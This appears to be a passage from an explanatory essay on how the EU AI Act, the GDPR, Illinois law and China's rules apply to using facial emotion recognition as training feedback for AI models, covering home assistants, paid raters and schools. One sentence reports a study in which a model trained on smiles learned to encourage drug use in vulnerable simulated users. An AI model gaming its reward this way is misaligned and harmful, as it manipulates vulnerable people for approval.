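The ban doesn't apply to a consumer assistant that watches its user through a webcam at home, but the assistant would still count as high-risk if it inferred emotions. In *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission classifies as high-risk a system that tracks players' faces for excitement, frustration and amusement to improve a game. It also includes a smartwatch that infers its wearer's mood, even if only the wearer sees the result. Chatbot companions that work through language are not specifically listed, but using voice or video calls to infer emotions could make them high-risk. The guidelines are a consultation draft, so the final version may differ.

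Deployers must give notice, but the Act doesn't place a deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. If someone bought a program that read their own face and kept the results to themselves, there might be no deployer who had to inform them. In *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), however, the European Commission explains that an organisation has authority over a system when it decides how and for what purposes to use it, even without technical control. A company that collects users' scores to train its assistant is making that kind of decision, so on that reading it would be a deployer as well as a provider and would have to inform its users.

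According to the law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), people must receive the notice by the time of first exposure, whether the video is analysed live or stored and analysed later. Fines for breaking the transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A person may use the same assistant for a recipe and then for a work report. The Commission's definition of a workplace includes virtual spaces and self-employment, so the second conversation might fall under the ban. The Commission exempts security systems that film stadium staff incidentally while watching the crowd, but it assumes that the operator tries to avoid screening workers. An assistant that many people use for work would film workers routinely, so the company might not be able to rely on this exemption.

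Separate bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people also apply at home. If an assistant trained on smiles learned to encourage drug use in vulnerable users, as Williams and colleagues' model did with simulated users, its developer could be liable even without intending the result. The ban on exploitation covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation and have the effect of distorting behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm.

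### Paid raters

AI companies pay people to compare answers from language models. A company might want to film these raters and use their expressions as an additional reward signal. The European Commission prohibits call centres from tracking their employees' emotions by webcam, and it applies the ban to contractors and volunteers as well as employees. On a plain reading, the ban covers the raters.

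The Commission allows call-centre workers to use emotion recognition for their own training if the results never reach the people who manage them and can't affect the working relationship. The company could argue that its use is similar because it wants to evaluate the answers, not the raters. But the exception is for workers' own training, which doesn't describe raters whose reactions are used to train an AI. Raters might also worry about losing work if their faces were unresponsive, whatever the company promised.

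A stronger argument relies on the exemption for development before a product reaches the market. The assistant is still in development, so collecting rewards for it could count as development activity. However, the company may have bought a finished emotion detector from another supplier, in which case it would be using that product in a workplace. The guidelines don't specify which system determines whether the exemption applies.

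The company could also try to predict which answer a rater prefers without inferring an emotion, as Chang and colleagues did with mouse movements and gaze. This might avoid the ban, but lawyers disagree about whether the ban also covers inferring intentions. The Commission thinks it does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* observes that the ban mentions only emotions, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions. If the Forum's reading is correct, software that predicted a rater's next choice would be more likely to be legal.

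### The reasons for the ban

Recital 44 gives the Act's reasons. It cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and lists their main shortcomings as "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Reliability, specificity and generalisability are three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues set for reading a feeling from a face, and the Commission's guidelines cite an article about their review. The recital adds that the systems can be discriminatory and intrusive, and that workers and students have less power than the institutions that would use the systems.

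The ban applies to students at school but not at home. The imbalance of power explains this limit better than doubts about the science do, because a student can't change schools as easily as a customer can change AI assistants. Doubts about the science apply equally in both places, since a detector is no more accurate at home.

This affects whether the ban would still make sense if the technology improved. *Teaching without emotions*, a blog post on the education ban, disagrees with critics who fear that better detectors would remove its justification. It interprets the ban as excluding a practice that is intrusive in itself where people can't meaningfully resist it. The recital partly supports that interpretation, since accurate emotion recognition would be at least as intrusive as inaccurate recognition. But the recital puts the scientific doubts first, so a company with a much better detector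 would have an argument for changing the law.

One objection to the ban is that it is too broad. In a school, it would cover a tutor that inferred frustration just to ask whether an explanation made sense, as well as one that reported inattentive students to the head teacher. A teacher is allowed to do either by looking at the students. Another objection is that the ban is too narrow, because a ten-year-old can use the same tutor at home, where there may be no teacher to notice that it has learned to tell jokes instead of explaining fractions.

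Both objections have some merit. The ban is easier to enforce than a rule based on how much harm each use could do, but it also forbids some harmless uses. The power imbalance is a good reason to accept that drawback in schools, but it doesn't justify weak protection for children elsewhere.

### Data protection and biometric consent

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies alongside the AI Act. A company that films identifiable users needs a legal basis for processing the video, such as consent. That consent must be informed and freely given, and the person must be able to withdraw it. Raters who depend on the company for income may not be free to refuse, and a parent may have to consent for a child.

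The GDPR gives biometric data special protection, but its definition of the term is narrower than the AI Act's. The European Commission notes in a footnote that only the GDPR's definition requires the data to allow or confirm someone's unique identification. A list of action units might be too crude to identify anyone. But OpenFace 3.0 also turns each face into a list of numbers, using a network first trained to recognise individuals, and those numbers may well identify people even if the developer only wants to know whether someone smiled. Deleting those numbers immediately and keeping only the smile score would reduce the risk, but the company would still have processed them.

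Parts of the United States have stricter consent rules. Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry. It is debatable whether the Act covers facial landmarks that nobody uses for identification.

### China's rules on human-like AI

China's Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Just Security, they cover services that imitate a person's personality and sustain emotional interaction through text, images, audio or video, with exemptions for uses such as ordinary customer service. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the measures make providers liable for violations.

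A draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to assess users' emotions and intervene in extreme cases. Such a duty would conflict with the European approach, since a company would have to do in China what it must limit in the EU. But the final measures might not include this duty, and even if they do, a provider might be able to comply by analysing what users write, which the EU's definition of emotion recognition doesn't cover.

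### Consent to a reaction

People can consent to something only if they know about it, but implicit feedback, such as a frown, is valuable because people give it without thinking. Users who agree to turn on a camera don't decide on each frown the way they decide whether to click a thumbs-up button, and some frowns may reveal an opinion they would have kept to themselves.

Telling people about the camera can change the signal. In the museum experiment by Li and colleagues, software read visitors' reactions more accurately when the team told them their faces would train Mario. That gain may be less useful to a developer than it looks, because some of those visitors were probably making faces on purpose. A user who smiles deliberately to get more of the same answers is giving explicit feedback, which a button would record more reliably. Other users may stiffen or look polite because they know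 a company is watching.

A company could explain everything when the user signs up and then rely on the user to forget. As the user forgot, their expressions would become more natural, but their consent would become less meaningful. A light that showed whenever the software was analysing the user's face would make consent more meaningful, but expressions less natural. A reasonable compromise is to record only occasional sessions, with the user's agreement each time, and let the user delete a recording before anyone trains on it. Deleting it after training is much less useful, because the user's reaction has already changed the model.

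Asking for consent also changes who is in the data. Suppose half of an assistant's users are satisfied with it, and 30% of them agree to turn on the camera, but only 10% of the other users do. Three quarters of the people recorded will then be satisfied users. The company could correct for this by asking everyone for a rating and weighting the recordings to match. Making the camera compulsory isn't an option, because people who have to accept it haven't freely consented.

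The camera may also capture people who haven't agreed to the analysis. If the student's sibling leans into view and laughs, the software may analyse a child who hasn't been told about it. The tutor could ignore every face except the student's, but to tell the two apart it might have to recognise the student, which would bring it under the GDPR's stricter rules on biometric data.
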